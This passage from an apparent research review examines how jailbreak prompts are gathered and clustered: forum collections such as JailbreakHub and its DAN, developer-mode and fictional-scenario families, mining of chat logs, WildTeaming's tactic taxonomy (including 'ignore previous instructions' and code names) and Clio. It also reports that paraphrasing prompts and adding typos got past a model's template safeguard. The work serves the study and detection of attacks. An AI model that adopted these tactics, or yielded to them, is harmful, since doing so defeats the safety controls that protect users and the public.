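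They also argue that open-ended instructions don't guarantee breadth, since Anthropic's and DEF CON's participants converged on areas that nobody had named as the main targets. Malicious use may be such an area in Anthropic's corpus, although its workers did see a list of example topics. The claim is harder to believe for DEF CON, because one cluster consists of mathematics questions, 359 of them from the contest, and mathematics is an odd subject for hundreds of attackers to settle on without some encouragement.

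To isolate the effect of instructions, one would have to vary them while holding the people and models fixed. As Weidinger and colleagues note, STAR didn't do this; it compared existing datasets. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) did so in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, with a language model as the attacker. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's from 2022, and rewrote each set nine ways, naming one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, for a total of 45 versions. The same attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five target models.

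Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, almost as much as changing the target model (1.31). More detailed instructions often lowered the success rate. For physical harm, it fell from 14.6% when the instructions named only the broad area to 12.5% when they named a specific harm. But for psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery", and that finding few harms in an area is evidence about the instructions as well as the model.

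This supports the sceptical reading of STAR, though only indirectly. Feffer and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, not how widely the attacks ranged across topics. Their attacker was also a language model, which may follow instructions more literally than a paid worker would.

The conversations that users flagged provide a different basis for comparison, because no red-teaming instructions shaped them. Nearly half (49%) are in three clusters: advice and recommendations, image analysis and software, and dialogues in which the model was unable to respond. Those clusters contain 52 of STAR's 3,976 dialogues, 28 of DEF CON's and 22 of Anthropic's. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since STAR's participants couldn't upload files and users may flag replies that are useless but not dangerous. But only one Anthropic dialogue is in the image analysis and software cluster, which fits Ganguli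 and colleagues' observation in 2022 that none of their workers had thought to attack the models' ability to write code.

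## Jailbreak prompts shared in online communities

Role-play attacks are missing from Anthropic's 2022 transcripts, but within months they were common on internet forums. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreak prompts and released the collection as JailbreakHub.

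The platforms' users mostly decided what counted as a jailbreak. A Reddit or Discord post became a candidate if its author had tagged it with a label such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass". Everything on the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak and the website JailbreakChat, which are both dedicated to jailbreaks, was automatically a candidate. Three people later checked 200 prompts from the jailbreak set and 200 from the rest, and agreed almost perfectly with one another (kappa 0.925).

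### Families built from copied wording

Shen and colleagues did not use embeddings to find attack families. They compared every pair of jailbreaks by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A common way to convert this distance $d$ into a similarity is to divide by the length of the longer text:

$$s(x,y)=1-\frac{d(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

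Turning "cat" into "chart" takes two insertions, so the two words have a similarity of 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

The 1,405 prompts make 986,310 pairs. Shen and colleagues linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, a threshold they chose after looking at how the similarities were distributed. This kept 0.457% of the pairs, or about 4,500 links. They then ran Louvain community detection on the resulting network. They chose Louvain because it reached the highest modularity of four algorithms (0.851, against 0.803 to 0.845 for the others), though it is likely to do well on this measure because it works by raising modularity. The four algorithms found between 127 and 140 communities, which gives some support for the number of groups but doesn't show that the algorithms put the same prompts together.

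Louvain found 131 communities, and 90.84% of them had fewer than nine prompts. These small communities lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts and two sources. The larger ones averaged 208 days, 24 accounts and seven sources. Shen and colleagues read and named eleven large communities (the percentage implies that there were twelve). Here they are in order of first appearance, with all dates in 2023:

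| Family | What its prompts do | First and last prompt | Days | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Turn ChatGPT into DAN ("do anything now"), a character exempt from the rules | 8 Jan – 11 Oct | 276 | 39 |
| Opposite | Ask for two answers, the second from a character who contradicts the first | 8 Jan – 20 Aug | 224 | 14 |
| Advanced | Combine several tactics, including a fictitious developer mode | 8 Feb – 15 Nov | 280 | 40 |
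| Start Prompt | Set the model's behaviour with a special opening prompt | 10 Feb – 20 Oct | 252 | 35 |
| Guidelines | Cancel the vendor's instructions and supply new ones | 16 Feb – 6 Sep | 202 | 16 |
| Virtualization | Describe an imaginary world and put the attack inside it | 28 Feb – 7 May | 68 | 7 |
| Fictional | Place the request among invented characters | 9 Mar – 29 Nov | 265 | 16 |
| Toxic | Demand profanity in every sentence | 11 Mar – 7 Dec | 271 | 39 |
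| Anarchy | Push for unethical or amoral answers | 3 Apr – 9 Sep | 159 | 22 |
| Narrative | Require answers in the style of a story | 28 May – 18 Dec | 204 | 24 |
| Exception | Claim that the usual ethical rules don't apply to this conversation | 16 Aug – 17 Dec | 123 | 32 |

Nearly all of these groups are tactics, whereas nearly all the groups in the crowdworker corpus were topics. Most of the jailbreak prompts are reusable templates into which a user pastes a request, so they have little topic to cluster on, which is probably the main reason for the difference.

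Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. The Basic family began on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a forum for sharing prompts, and took about a month to reach other parts of Reddit and Discord. Anarchy began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The delay seems deliberate, because people posting the prompts asked others not to spread them to public platforms. Exception and Narrative appeared only on FlowGPT, a website where users publish prompts.

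The overall direction of movement between platforms is less certain. The first version of the paper, with data up to May 2023, described a shift from public platforms to private ones such as Discord. The final version, which adds seven months of data, describes a shift to prompt-sharing websites, which are public.

Shen and colleagues suggest that effective jailbreaks get passed on and altered while weak ones disappear, and that some communities grew large because their prompts worked. Their tests support this only in part. On GPT-3.5, 55 prompts from the large communities succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and 129 prompts from the small ones 64.4%. Of the prompts from large communities, 27% succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of those from small ones. But after OpenAI updated the model in November 2023, average success fell to 10.3% for the large communities and 16.2%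 for the small ones. The only three prompts that still worked more than 80% of the time came from small communities, so an analyst who read only the large clusters would have missed them.

### The same prompts on a map of meaning

Shen and colleagues also mapped jailbreaks and ordinary prompts by embedding them with all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a small general-purpose sentence encoder, and reducing the 384 dimensions to two with UMAP. Most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts in an area that the mapping software summarised as "game-player-user-story". The team read those ordinary prompts and found that many were requests for ChatGPT to play a character, as jailbreaks often are. They concluded that jailbreaks would be hard to detect by meaning.

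That conclusion depends a good deal on which ordinary prompts are on the map. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reused JailbreakHub to test jailbreak detectors but discarded its ordinary prompts, because the forums they came from are mostly devoted to role-playing and world-building. Harmless and harmful role-plays probably look alike on such forums. They instead took ordinary prompts from WildChat, a log of real conversations with chatbots. A language model they fine-tuned on one month of labelled examples caught 98% of the jailbreaks in their data and wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary prompts. Fine-tuning on labels is a much stronger method than looking at a map, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, jailbreaks seem fairly easy to distinguish from everyday prompts but not from harmless role-play.

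The encoder may have added to the overlap. The average jailbreak in JailbreakHub is 555 tokens long, probably more than such a small encoder can process. The map may therefore mainly show how prompts begin, and many jailbreaks begin by introducing a character.

### What each distance captures

Edit distance measures copied wording. It works well for tracing which prompts were adapted from which, because a typical forum user takes an existing prompt, renames the character, adds a rule and posts the result. Embeddings come closer to measuring meaning and give little information about who copied whom.

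Edit distance and embeddings can group the same prompts differently, as a harmless example shows. Suppose someone posts the prompt "You are a pirate. Answer every question in rhyme." A second user rewrites it as "Play the buccaneer and reply to me only with verse." A third posts "You are a plumber. Answer every question in detail." Counting edits in whole words instead of characters keeps the arithmetic short. The plumber prompt differs from the original in two of nine words, so its similarity is 0.78 and it is linked to the original. The buccaneer prompt shares no words with the original, so its similarity is 0 and it is not linked. (Counting characters would raise that figure somewhat, since any two English sentences have letters in common.) A sentence encoder would probably place the buccaneer prompt closer to the original than the plumber prompt, because it also asks for a pirate who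 answers in verse, and so keep the paraphrase in the original's cluster.

Louvain may still group a paraphrase with the original if the collection also contains an intermediate version, such as a half-rewritten pirate prompt, that is similar enough to link to both. Some of the large families seem to depend on such chains of links. Shen and colleagues report each family's average closeness centrality. On the usual definition, this is 1 when every prompt links directly to every other, and it falls as the paths between them get longer. Virtualization scores 0.975, so its prompts are nearly all close copies of one another. Exception scores 0.463, which means that two of its prompts are typically about two links apart, so many pairs must be less than half alike.

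Length also affects edit distance, regardless of lineage. Prompts average 426 tokens in the Basic family and 934 in the Advanced family. If someone copied a 426-token prompt word for word and added text until it had 934 tokens, the similarity of the two versions under the formula above would be at most about 426/934, or 0.46, which is too low for a link. The copy might end up in another family even though it contains the entire original. This could explain part of the boundary between Basic and Advanced, since Advanced prompts also build on the idea of an unrestricted alter ego.

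After the November 2023 update, GPT-3.5 refused many known jailbreak templates even when the request inside was to add 1 and 1. Shen and colleagues suspected a hidden safeguard that recognised the templates, so they tried disguising them. Paraphrasing the prompts with another language model raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 36% and 38%, and putting typos into 5% of the words raised it to 39%. A copy with a few typos would stay in its edit-distance family, whereas a full paraphrase could easily drop out, yet both got past the safeguard about equally often. Neither similarity in wording nor similarity in meaning could therefore have predicted which altered prompts would work. GPT-3.5 is now outdated, but anyone who blocks attacks by their resemblance to known ones faces the same problem.

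### Looking for unreported jailbreaks in chat logs

Forum collections contain only the jailbreak prompts people chose to post. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a visual tool for finding unposted ones in logs of ordinary chatbot use. They tried it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has a million conversations, and on WildChat, which then had over half a million.

The analyst first filters the log, for example by model, language or type of harmful content. The tool joins the user's messages in each conversation into one text, embeds it with all-mpnet-base-v2 and uses UMAP to place it on a two-dimensional map. The map also shows 666 known jailbreaks as reference points, the same number that Shen and colleagues had found by May 2023. The tool draws contours around dense areas, labels them with keywords and colours them by attack success rate. An attack counts as successful if OpenAI's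 moderation system flagged any of the model's replies. The analyst then selects a region by hand, as no algorithm assigns conversations to clusters.

Leaving the model's replies out of the embedding avoids the refusal clusters found in the crowdworker transcripts. The reference points help with finding new jailbreaks, since a dense area with a high success rate and few known jailbreaks nearby is a good place to look.

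One expert who tested the tool did this with LMSYS-Chat-1M, filtered down to 399 flagged English conversations with GPT-4. The expert noticed a cluster well away from the known jailbreaks. Of the 28 conversations in the selected region, 25 counted as successful. Many opened the same way, asking the model to begin its reply with a content warning and then write sexual fiction. An internet search showed that the LMSYS-Chat-1M paper had already described this prompt, so it was not new, although the reference set lacked it. The success rate should be treated with some caution because the expert had kept only flagged conversations.

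Another expert looked for attacks that work over several turns. The expert filtered WildChat for conversations in which the model refused at first and later produced harmful content, which left 503, including a group built around a sexual persona. These prompts shared many keywords with known jailbreaks but no long passages. Edit distance might well have missed the connection, which makes them a real case of the buccaneer problem. The expert also found that one user had got past a refusal by sending the same prompt again. The cluster led the expert to this conversation, but only reading it turn by turn revealed the repetition.

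All nine experts who used the tool found jailbreaks with it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the map an average of 6.33 for how easily it led them to suspicious conversations, but only 4.89 for how easily it showed what a group had in common, the lowest of the ten effectiveness scores. Two experts asked for more representative keywords. The clusters seem to have helped experts find conversations to read more than they helped them understand what those conversations had in common.

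This evidence is encouraging but modest. Two of the nine experts had also helped Jin and colleagues decide what the tool should do, and the evaluation did not compare it with a simpler method, such as sorting conversations by their similarity to known jailbreaks. The evaluation also did not measure how many jailbreaks the experts missed. The filters and the success rates both rely on the moderation system, so harmful replies that the system fails to recognise are the most likely to stay hidden.

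### How families go out of date

That tool's reference set ended in May 2023, before some of JailbreakHub's large families had appeared. Piet and colleagues measured how quickly such knowledge becomes outdated. Their benchmark contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023.

About 900 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub. The other 3,000 simulate how people might have used JailbreakChat, a site where visitors voted for the prompts that worked. Piet and colleagues extracted 76 reusable prompts and their voting history from 188 archived snapshots of the site, then randomly drew ten prompts for each day. In about half of the draws, a prompt's chance of being drawn depended on its total votes, to imitate novices who use well-known prompts. In the rest, it depended on how fast its votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. In the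 simulated data, one prompt after another becomes popular and dominates the daily draws for a while. Although the simulation is based on votes rather than actual attacks, it shows how much the mix of jailbreaks can change even with only 76 prompts to draw from.

A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues prevented most of this decline by retraining the detector every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels. It then caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary prompts. They attribute this to how slowly reusable jailbreaks change. Their sampling may also have contributed. Prompts with many votes keep reappearing in the sample, so the later months contain many templates that the detector has already seen with other requests.

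Retraining didn't prepare the detector for unfamiliar kinds of attack. When Piet and colleagues tested it on successful attacks from two automated search methods, it caught only 14% and 10% of them. Another method extracts the suspected template from a prompt and tests whether it gets a model to answer other harmful questions. This method groups prompts by their effect on a model, so unfamiliar wording matters less. It caught 79% and 51% of the same attacks.

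The dates of JailbreakHub's families suggest much faster change. A list of families fixed on 1 March 2023 could have included six of the eleven: Basic, Opposite, Advanced, Start Prompt, Guidelines and Virtualization. None of these six gained a new prompt in December. The three families that did, Toxic, Narrative and Exception, all began after 1 March.

Much of the contrast with the detector's slow decline probably comes from the different methods used to identify jailbreaks. An edit-distance family ends when people stop posting close copies. If people rewrite a DAN prompt from scratch, the old family may end and a small new one may begin, even though the tactic is the same. A detector that has learned more general features of jailbreaks may still recognise the rewritten version. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Basic family stopped spreading after October 2023 because vendors kept patching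 their models against it. That may be right, but the data show only that people stopped posting close copies, and the tactic may have continued in different wording.

The families also depend on what people call a jailbreak. Piet and colleagues began with 3,219 prompts labelled as jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, more than twice the number in the published analysis, so they evidently used a different version of the data. Removing duplicates left 2,674, and they accepted only 938 of these as universal jailbreaks, meaning templates that work with any harmful request. They discarded 1,036 prompts from FlowGPT alone, mostly long role-plays designed to produce explicit stories. Exception and Narrative, the two newest large families, appeared only on FlowGPT and have keywords such as "char", "explicit" and "rpg", so many of their prompts may also be sexual role-plays. In one of Shen and colleagues'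 tests, a model given an Exception prompt declined to write campaign emails because its character existed only for sexual purposes. Much of the apparent change in tactics during 2023 could therefore be a change in topic, as a website for sexual role-play became a larger source of prompts.

### Collections since 2023

Later collections only partly show what happened next. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Prompts and Malicious Queries*, sorted 448 prompts found online into five categories and ten patterns. *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) introduced JailbreakDB, a much larger collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. It pools datasets from research on attacks and defences, so it isn't a sample of what communities share. It has columns for each prompt's source and tactic but not its date, so researchers can't use it to trace families of prompts over time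 the way Shen and colleagues did.

Some of the old tactics have survived. In a red-teaming challenge analysed in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), role-play was the most frequent ingredient of attacks that combined several techniques. It occurred 331 times, 240 of them in a variant called "Virtual AI". The name appears to mean asking the model to act as a different AI, in which case the idea behind DAN has outlasted its original wording by about two years. Experts now seem to favour other methods. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, and 19 use ciphers to disguise the request and the answer. That tactic defines none of JailbreakHub's eleven large families. The difference may reflect who wrote the attacks as much as when they were written, since neither the challenge participants nor the experienced red-teamers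 are a sample of forum users.

Repeating the JailbreakHub study today would be harder because some of its sources are gone. JailbreakChat is no longer maintained, and the technology news site PiunikaWeb reported in December 2025 that Reddit had banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak and that its users were moving to Discord and decentralised platforms (Cubbins, 2025). Cybercrime forums are unlikely to replace these sources. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) describes long discussions there about jailbroken AI, but surprisingly little about people using it.

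## Jailbreak tactics extracted from chat logs

Most of the forum prompts in JailbreakHub are templates with no request in them, so they tend to cluster by tactic without extra processing. Prompts in ordinary chat logs do contain a request, so an embedding of the whole prompt mixes what the user wants with how the user asks for it. One way to separate the two is to have a language model write a short description of every tactic it finds in each prompt, then embed and cluster the descriptions instead of the prompts.

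Suppose a user asks for a drug recipe in the form of a play and replaces the drug's name with a code word. The language model might describe the tactics as "puts the request in a play script" and "replaces sensitive words with code names". Neither description mentions drugs, so clustering can group the first with requests for plays about fraud and the second with coded questions about weapons. The prompt then belongs to two families instead of one.

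### How WildTeaming mined its tactics

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) presents WildTeaming, a system that mines jailbreak tactics from the chat logs LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, then combines them into new attacks. Jin and colleagues' experts searched the same two logs by eye.

They started with single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation system had flagged the prompt or the reply. To remove plain requests, they sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept it only if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the new reply harmful. They reasoned that a safety-trained model should refuse a plain harmful request, so a prompt that draws a harmful reply probably contains some trick. This left 16,854 prompts, 7,873 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 8,981 from WildChat. The filter is rough because a lightly trained model probably answers many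 plain requests too, and it discards jailbreaks that fail on Tulu2-7B even if they work on other models.

The team read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 "seed" tactics. GPT-4 then reduced every prompt to the plain request inside it, compared that request with the full prompt, and listed the tactics that turned the request into the prompt. Both versions share a topic, so they should differ mostly in tactics. GPT-4 had the seed list in its instructions but could add its own tactics, each with a name and a one-sentence definition.

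Finally, Jiang and colleagues embedded the definitions with the encoder Nomic Embed and clustered them at a threshold of 0.75, presumably a cosine similarity. They used the definitions because tactics with very different names sometimes meant the same thing. This grouped 105,438 tactic mentions, or 6.26 per prompt, into 5,688 clusters. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) write in *The Art of the Jailbreak* that WildTeaming clustered 5.7k real jailbreaks, but 5.7k is the number of clusters.

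These are the fifteen commonest tactics in the main text of the paper:

| Tactic | What it does | Share | Close match in the seed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious scenario | Places the request in an invented situation | 15.5% | No |
| Assign personality | Gives the model traits that favour a harmful answer | 8.8% | Yes |
| Enforce compliance | Orders the model to obey | 8.2% | Yes |
| Add a leading sentence | Supplies the first words of the answer | 8.0% | Yes |
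| Irrelevant distractors | Surrounds the request with unrelated objects or scenes | 7.0% | Yes |
| Code by pseudonym | Replaces harmful words with code names | 4.3% | Yes |
| Nuanced expressions | Softens the wording | 4.2% | Yes |
| Objectify the character | Treats a character as a thing | 4.1% | No |
| Enforce rule-breaking | Tells the model to break its rules | 3.7% | Yes |
| Enforce style constraint | Adds demands about style | 2.6% | Yes |
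| Nest requests | Folds the request into another task, such as translation | 2.5% | Yes |
| Irrelevant instructions | Adds demands about unrelated aspects of the answer | 2.5% | Yes |
| Templated output format | Prescribes a layout for the answer | 2.4% | Yes |
| Surrogate modality | Recasts the request as a script, conversation or data file | 1.7% | Yes |
| Ignore previous instructions | Tells the model to disregard what came before | 1.7% | Yes |

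None of the fifteen is a topic, so the extraction step removed much of the topic content, as intended, but not all of it. One of the seeds is role-play as a sexual character, and one of the larger clusters in the paper's appendix is "using coded language for explicit content".

Jiang and colleagues considered putting a content warning before the harmful text a new tactic, but it was already known. One of Jin and colleagues' experts also came across it, and it is reassuring that two such different methods found the same trick.

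### Tactics or just writing requests?

Some entries in the table could describe ordinary requests. The seed example for a style constraint is a demand for descriptive prose and exciting dialogue. The demand may be a distraction meant to hide a harmful request, or the user may want a story with good dialogue. The seed list also includes asking politely.

GPT-4 was likely to label ambiguous text as a jailbreak tactic. Its instructions described every text as a jailbreak made by revising a plain request and called for a list of all the strategies that applied, though they also included a warning against inventing irrelevant ones. The worked example identifies five tactics in one short prompt, which may have led GPT-4 to treat five as a normal number.

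Jiang and colleagues ran the same extraction on three public safety-training datasets, which they consider not adversarial enough. If most of those prompts are plain requests, the results roughly show how many tactics GPT-4 lists when a prompt contains few. It listed an average of 1.8 to 2.1 per prompt, so it wasn't just copying the example, but it did find something in nearly every prompt. The chat prompts averaged 6.26, which is well above that, though perhaps a quarter to a third of those tactics could be features that any request might have.

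### What the threshold does to the count

The threshold works like the cut-off in Shen and colleagues' network of copied prompts, except that it applies to the cosine similarity of two definitions. In the simplest version, each set of definitions connected by links is one cluster. Raising the threshold can only remove links, so the number of clusters stays the same or goes up.

Take four definitions: "frames the request as fiction", "sets the request in an imaginary world", "asks for a play script" and "claims to be a doctor". Suppose that fiction and imaginary world have a similarity of 0.85, imaginary world and play script 0.78, and fiction and play script 0.70, while the doctor has 0.55 with each of the others. (The numbers are invented.)

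| Threshold | Clusters if a chain of links is enough | Clusters if every pair must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 4 |

The count of 5,688 clusters depends on both the 0.75 threshold and the rule for joining a cluster. Jiang and colleagues give the encoder and the threshold but not the clustering algorithm. They also report no count for any other threshold, so it is unclear whether a threshold of 0.70 would have halved the count or barely changed it.

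The clusters printed in the paper suggest that the 0.75 threshold is too strict in some places and too loose in others. One cluster contains seven ways of saying that the user sets the request in a fictional scenario, which is what deduplication should produce. Another, named "roleplay as a rule-breaking entity", also contains threats against the model's existence, which most people would call a separate tactic. Some similar tactics remain in separate clusters, such as "code language using symbols" and "using coded language for explicit content", or "fictional justifications" and an alternate universe without real-world constraints. No single threshold is likely to fix both problems, because some different tactics have more similar definitions than some versions of the same tactic do.

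The small overlap between the two logs is another reason for doubt. LMSYS-Chat-1M has 2,526 clusters and WildChat has 3,903, which together is only 741 more than the combined total of 5,688. If the team clustered both logs together, only those 741 clusters, or 13%, contain tactics from both. Users of similar chatbots in the same period are unlikely to have invented such different tactics. More likely, many clusters are one-off phrasings by GPT-4. Some of the difference could be real, though, because a separate analysis of the two logs found more conversations that tested models' limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M and many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat.

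It is also unclear how much of the data the large clusters cover. The shares in the table above add up to 77%. A pie chart in the appendix uses different names and shows a much flatter distribution, led by "specific detailed instructions" (5.9%) and "fictional justifications" (5.3%). Its top fifteen clusters hold about 25%. If the table's figures are shares of prompts, the fifteen tactics account for only about 12% of mentions, which doesn't match the chart either. The table probably uses broader groups than the chart. The chart's long tail could also come from splitting a few common tactics into hundreds of near-duplicate clusters, though Jiang and colleagues take it as a sign of diversity.

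People who have used the released data also count its tactics differently. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports over 13,000, while Hossain and colleagues extracted 912 strategies. I would treat 5,688 as the output of one setting, not an estimate of how many ways there are to jailbreak a model.

### Comparing sources of different sizes

Jiang and colleagues also counted clusters in other sources of attacks and concluded that the chat logs contain the richest set of tactics. But they had 16,854 chat prompts and at most 1,400 from any other source, and a larger sample nearly always contains more clusters.

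The published figures allow a partial correction. Suppose someone draws $m$ of the $N$ chat prompts at random. Every one of the $K$ clusters occurs in at least one prompt, and any given prompt has a chance of $m/N$ of being in the sample. The expected number of clusters in the sample is therefore at least

$$K\cdot\frac{m}{N}$$

For 500 prompts, that is 5,688 × 500/16,854, or about 169. The true figure is probably much higher, because common tactics occur in many prompts. The last column gives this minimum for each source, treating the clusters as fixed:

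| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Clusters | Minimum for as many chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (forum jailbreaks) | 666 | 6.57 | 510 | 225 |
| TrustLLM (jailbreak templates) | 1,400 | 3.24 | 280 | 472 |
| PAIR (automated attacks) | 400 | 4.64 | 162 | 135 |
| TAP (automated attacks) | 398 | 4.68 | 149 | 134 |
| PAP (automated attacks) | 398 | 3.93 | 118 | 134 |
| Safe-RLHF (safety training) | 500 | 2.07 | 84 | 169 |
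| HH-RLHF (safety training) | 500 | 1.77 | 66 | 169 |
| Safety Llamas (safety training) | 500 | 1.82 | 66 | 169 |

The chat logs are more varied than TrustLLM, PAP and all three safety-training datasets, even at equal size. The same calculation for WildChat alone gives at least 173 clusters for about 400 prompts, which makes it more varied than PAIR and TAP as well. Only the comparison with the forum jailbreaks is unresolved, because the minimum for the chat logs is too low to show which source is more varied. The 666 forum prompts, from Shen and colleagues' early data, contain 510 clusters and slightly more tactics per prompt than the chat logs.

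So the claim of greater diversity mostly holds, at least if diversity means the number of clusters. The cause is less clear. Jiang and colleagues describe testing only the chat prompts on Tulu2-7B, so the comparison with safety-training data may partly be between attacks that worked and requests not selected for success. Longer prompts also give GPT-4 more tactics to list.

The unit of analysis matters a lot when clustering forum jailbreaks. Grouping 1,405 whole prompts by edit distance gave 131 communities, whereas extracting tactics from fewer than half as many prompts gave 510 clusters.

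### Which tactics occur together

Because each prompt can have several tactics, an analyst can look for combinations. The appendix shows these for the fifteen largest clusters in a chord diagram, where bands connect tactics that occur in the same prompts. Jiang and colleagues report that the smaller clusters often occur with four dominant ones: fictional justifications, specific detailed instructions, sexual character assignment and "content normalization through competition narratives".

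Some of this must be coincidence. Specific detailed instructions account for 5.9% of mentions, or about 6,200. If each mention comes from a different prompt, 37% of all prompts contain that tactic, and an unrelated tactic would occur alongside it 37% of the time. A fairer measure divides the observed number of shared prompts by the number expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{lift}(A,B)=\frac{n_{AB}\,N}{n_A\,n_B}$$

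Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of prompts with each tactic, $n_{AB}$ is the number with both, and $N$ is the total number of prompts. A lift of 1 means the tactics are unrelated.

The competition narrative and sexual character assignment are more interesting because each occurs in at most about 7% of prompts, so chance is a poor explanation if other tactics often accompany them. Users may have learned to combine these tactics. Alternatively, a few users may have sent the same long template many times, and the repeats would remain in the data because the mining steps that Jiang and colleagues list remove duplicate tactics but not duplicate prompts. Counting each template once would help distinguish these explanations.

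### The influence of the seeds and of GPT-4

Thirteen of the fifteen most common tactics closely match a seed. GPT-4's instructions favored such matches, because they allowed a new tactic only if the list had nothing similar. But the seeds would probably match the most common tactics anyway. If the 200 prompts were a random sample, the readers had almost no chance of missing a tactic present in 5% of prompts, and a 13% chance of missing one present in 1%. To separate the two effects, someone could delete a common seed from the list, repeat the extraction, and see whether GPT-4 finds the tactic again and how often.

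*ATTCK-R* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revises its own list of tactics, and its results show a similar pattern. Six of the eight tactics that most often ended up on the list had been there from the start. The two new ones, "progressive context anchoring" and "incremental context framing", have such similar names that they may be the same tactic.

The seeds account for at most 35 of the 5,688 clusters, though, because all mentions of one seed share a definition and so fall into one cluster. The rest come from definitions that GPT-4 wrote itself. If it processed each prompt separately, with only the seed list for reference, it couldn't reuse a name it had already coined. It would then describe the same tactic in new words each time, and the number of clusters would keep growing with the number of prompts even if users had stopped inventing tactics.

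### Clio and the choice of question

Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), Anthropic's system for studying how people use its assistant Claude, also has a language model describe texts before clustering them. The model answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done. Clio then embeds the answers with all-mpnet-base-v2, groups them with k-means, and has Claude name the clusters and arrange them in a hierarchy. The differences between LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat mentioned above were found using Clio.

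The question determines the subject of the clusters. Asking for the overall topic produces clusters of topics, while asking about the user's prompting style, another of the paper's examples, should produce clusters closer to tactics. Choosing the question controls the clustering more directly than choosing an encoder or instructing it to ignore the topic. But each answer goes into only one cluster, so an attack that combines three tactics appears in one cluster per question, whereas WildTeaming would put it in three.

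Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages, which Claude had written for 20 known categories. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the categories, then matched each cluster to a category from the correct list. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, in 18 categories, accuracy fell to 84%. The team thinks this was probably because Claude was evasive when writing and summarising such material, and because some categories overlapped.

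These are good results for sorting conversations into known topics. They are weaker evidence that Clio can discover unknown groups, because it had the correct categories for the last step. The test also didn't cover tactics. Reviewers checked 200 summaries of real conversations and found 96% of them accurate. The main errors were in long conversations with several subjects, where the summaries left out some requests but tended to keep the most harmful ones, so these errors should matter less for finding misuse.

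According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Clio protects privacy in ordinary reports by discarding small clusters, such as those with fewer than 50 chats. Anthropic's safety staff skip that step and can trace a cluster back to accounts. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the cluster revealed a coordinated network, which Anthropic removed. In another, many accounts used an identical complex prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues say that simple string matching would have missed several of the cases they found. String matching would probably have caught the role-play prompts, since edit distance is best at detecting copied structure.

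Clusters can also show where other safeguards fail, which a list of tactics alone, like WildTeaming's, can't. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score how concerning conversations were, then compared each cluster's average score with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged its conversations. The two mostly matched (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained fictional role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexual content.

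The team also found k-means surprisingly effective, although they think conversations form a continuum rather than separate groups. If jailbreak tactics also form a continuum, there may be no correct number of families, however well the threshold is chosen.

### Extraction since 2025

Researchers who define categories by hand end up with far fewer. *Guarding the Guardrails* drew on earlier taxonomies and its own red-teaming challenge to define seven families: impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. Many of WildTeaming's common tactics fit easily into these. *JailBound* (2026) puts attacks that combine several tactics in a separate category. WildTeaming's prompts average six tactics each, so most of them would probably go into that category, and the analyst would no longer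 see which tactics people combine.

Automated systems now also extract tactics from their own attempts. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) distilled seven prompt-injection strategies this way. Two of them accounted for about 80% of the stored examples, and two others had only one each. HDBSCAN would have discarded the last two as noise, but a system that names each strategy directly can keep them.

*RedCoder* (2025) asks a language model to compare a failed attack with a later successful one and identify which change made the attack succeed, then stores the answer for retrieval without clustering it. GPT-4's lists in WildTeaming include everything that looks like a tactic, whether or not it helped, so this comparison could remove many irrelevant entries. However, one pair is weak evidence, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Testing a template on other harmful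 questions, as Piet and colleagues do, would be a useful check.

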